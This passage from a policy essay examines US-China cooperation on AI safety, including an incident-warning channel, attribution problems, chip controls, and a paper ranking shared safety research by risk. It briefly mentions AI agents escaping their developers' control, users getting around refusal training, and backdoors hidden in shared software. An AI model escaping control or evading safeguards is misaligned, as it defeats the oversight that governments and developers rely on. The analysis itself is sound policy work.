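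A new body looks unlikely soon. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's position does not rule out direct arrangements with China, since his administration negotiated the incident channel.

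The lack of a neutral body matters more for some tasks than for others. The United States and the Soviet Union tested a polio vaccine without one, and two governments can exchange a warning by themselves. If the criminals released a pathogen, the WHO could coordinate much of the medical response, although the United States has left it. The lack matters most in the sabotage case, because the accused government might open a company's records to an outside investigator but not to its rival, and there is no investigator that both governments trust.

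### A danger that is also a source of power

Nobody wanted to keep smallpox as a disease, even if some soldiers wanted it as a weapon. But the United States and China both want more AI because they expect it to strengthen their economies and armed forces, so neither could try to eliminate it. At most, they could try to prevent or contain particular failures while continuing to build more capable systems.

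US chip controls illustrate the conflict. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to keep their lead. He thought this competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. He may be right about a narrow promise to keep humans in charge, but his view is less convincing for cooperation that requires one side to show the other its technology.

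AI is dual use to an unusual degree. A model that can find weaknesses in a hospital's computers for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker. Smallpox research was also dual use, but the vaccine the Soviet Union sent abroad gave recipient countries no weapon. A detailed account of an AI failure might show a rival what the model can do, how to get around its safeguards and which of the victim's systems are open to attack.

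This is why the condition fails for the stray agent and for suspected sabotage. In the criminal case, the governments could share a lot of information that has little military use, such as suspects' names, payment records and the address of a server. They would be more careful with the attack software.

### Attribution and blame

Attribution means establishing who or what caused a harmful event. After an AI incident, investigators would have to identify the model, find out who was running it and decide whether anyone intended the harm. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others. If the attackers used a Chinese open-weight model, for example, its origin would be weak evidence of where they were, because anyone could have downloaded it.

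Some AI incidents may be easier to trace than an outbreak. A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep records of what users asked and what the model did, and may be able to identify the account involved within hours. There is no such record of how the first COVID-19 patient became infected. But the company decides which records to keep and disclose, and a foreign government cannot easily tell whether they are complete.

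The planned channel fits this problem badly because, as Bessent described it, each side would warn the other about its own models. If a stray agent's origin were unknown, both governments might wait because neither would know whether the model was its own. A rule allowing either side to report an unexplained agent without accusing anyone would fill this gap.

Intent would be the hardest thing to establish. A government that caused an accident would send a warning and deny any hostile purpose, but so might a government that wanted to disguise an attack. The warning would therefore persuade a rival only if it came with evidence that an attacker would find difficult to fake, such as records that outsiders could check, which would be much more convincing than a telephone call from a minister.

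If the evidence were inconclusive, the injured government might retaliate. Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* describes how retaliation could escalate a military crisis. If forces respond with AI-enabled weapons, those weapons may also fail or be misused by commanders, and the rival may then retaliate for the new harm. The promise to keep humans involved in major operations could slow this escalation, but it would not help those humans determine whether the original failure was an accident.

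Blame could undermine cooperation even when criminals cause the crisis. The US government's response to the hacking incident linked to China shows how quickly the origin of an attack can become part of the rivalry. If a gang worked from Chinese territory with an American model, each government could say that the other should have stopped it. The two governments would find it easier to work together if both condemned the gang before arguing over who had made its tools.

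### The lack of a reliable remedy

The smallpox vaccine worked against the disease everywhere, and laboratories could check a batch with a standard test. No comparable remedy exists for AI systems. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users still find ways around the training. Bucknall and colleagues warn that current safety methods offer limited guarantees and may work less well on systems that act by themselves. Mathematical proofs can show that simpler software follows its rules, but this approach is far from ready for language models or complex agents.

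Responders would still have useful tools. Companies can shut down a model they host, network operators can disconnect affected machines, and engineers can repair the weaknesses an attacker is using. These measures can work faster than vaccination, because one company can disable a model worldwide at once. They can also cause harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the system. None of them reliably removes an open-weight model from every computer.

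An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, proposes several layers of protection. Governments would try to prevent incidents and also prepare to contain those that occur, partly through crisis hotlines. This resembles the 2014 Ebola response, when health workers had no vaccine but knew how to contain the disease. The comparison holds only partly, because the methods used against Ebola had stopped earlier outbreaks, while nobody has tested a joint response to an AI crisis.

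In the sabotage case, the two governments would need to reduce mistrust as well as repair the technical fault. Engineers might stop the damage within hours and still be unable to show that nobody intended it.

Rival states can cooperate even without a remedy, as the polio vaccine trials showed. The United States and China could look for better safety methods together, as long as the research did not give either country an advantage it wanted to deny the other.

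### Which safety research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues identify four ways in which joint safety research could harm a country that takes part. It could make AI in general more capable, including for dangerous purposes. It could help the rival more than the country itself. It could expose secrets, such as the weak points of a power grid. And it could give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

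The danger to capabilities arises because safety and usefulness often improve together. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give more answers like the ones those people prefer. Developers used this method to improve models' behavior, and it also improved their performance.

The paper compares four areas of research against these risks.

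| Area | Example | Main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors learn about chips and security | Less difficult |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | States shape the rules to favour their own companies | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | Building a shared computing centre | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | More difficult |
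| Evaluations | Testing a model's ability to hack | Test methods help a rival bring out dangerous abilities | More difficult |

Verification looks promising because the inspector only has to confirm a claim that somebody has already made, without discovering anything new about the model. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over each other's territory with approved sensors of limited resolution, so each side knew in advance what the other could see. Developing the verification tool jointly would also give both countries more reason to trust it. Either might try to hide a flaw in it, so the paper suggests publishing the software and paying outsiders who find faults.

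Protocols carry less risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. For the new incident channel, the most useful protocol would set a common definition of an AI incident, how serious an event must be to report, and what information a government should pass on. Washington and Beijing have left these points open, and they could settle them without revealing secrets about any model.

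The governments also plan to exchange good practice in testing advanced models, which is closer to the difficult end of the list. Testers often have to work to bring out a model's full abilities, and a rival could use the same techniques to get more out of its own models. The risk is small if the governments compare methods for detecting false or biased answers, but sharing how they measure skill at cyberattack could reveal a great deal.

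The paper's ranking is based on reasoned judgement rather than an experiment. Bucknall and colleagues leave the benefits of each area to later research, so a low-risk project could turn out to be of little use. Their broad definition of cooperation includes countries that agree on a goal and then pursue it separately, which may be no more than parallel action. Some forms of verification are also risky, because tools built into AI chips could require detailed knowledge of the hardware that the United States is trying to keep from China.

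### Why some expect cooperation

People who expect cooperation can point to precedents on equally sensitive technology. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic design of locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Locks on Soviet weapons made Americans safer too, and the early designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Later in the Cold War the two countries worked together on methods for checking nuclear tests. By the same reasoning, the United States and China would each benefit if the other's companies could stop their AI agents from escaping.

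The current U.S. and Chinese governments have also kept talking. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and expected to meet again in Miami in December. Alarm has also grown inside the industry. According to ABC News, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both announced slowdowns in September. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank Center for American Progress, argues that the U.S.-China dialogue could help by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

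Sceptics reply that competition limits what the talks can achieve. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned even as he announced the slowdown that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. New chip restrictions and an unfinished tariff deal could also damage relations, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

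Some Chinese observers were sceptical too. Before the September talks, the columnist Chen Xia told readers to expect only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", as Asia Times reported. Chen argued that Washington would not give way on access to technology and was courting China for the sake of the November elections. The first two predictions look right so far, since the channel has no published duties and the chip limits have become stricter. The claim about the elections looks weaker, because Trump discussed AI with Xi again after the elections.

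The sceptics' evidence counts mostly against ambitious cooperation, such as a joint slowdown or shared research on the most capable models. A warning system requires much less cooperation and is therefore more likely. Governments that refuse to share a model might still tell each other that one has escaped.

### Why some think it unwise

Opponents can accept that cooperation is possible and still worry that it would help China catch up, expose American secrets or give hostile officials a way into important systems. Bessent supports the incident channel, but his argument that the American lead is the best defence adds to this worry. If safety depends on staying ahead, anything that narrows the lead could make the United States less safe. Chinese officials could similarly fear that American inspectors would learn about their chips and data centres.

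According to the analysis by Bucknall and colleagues, the risks of cooperation vary with the subject, so governments can define an incident together without exchanging attack techniques or opening their best models to each other. The nuclear locks show that a country can share a safety measure and keep the more sensitive knowledge to itself. Separating the two is harder when a safety method also improves a model's performance, and holding such a method back may be reasonable.

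A government could also report an invented fault so that its rival shuts down a useful system, or send many trivial warnings to learn how the other side responds. It could join the dialogue to appear responsible while continuing dangerous work in secret. Cooperation would not necessarily expose that work, since years of successful cooperation on smallpox revealed nothing about the Soviet weapons.

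These dangers are a reason to keep the channel narrow and to check what comes through it. A warning need not oblige the other government to shut anything down, and it can include technical details for that government's engineers to test. Without a channel, each government would still have to interpret a sudden failure in the other's systems, but with less information and less time. The dangers are therefore a strong argument against joint work on powerful models, but a weak one against an agreed way to report that a model has gone wrong.
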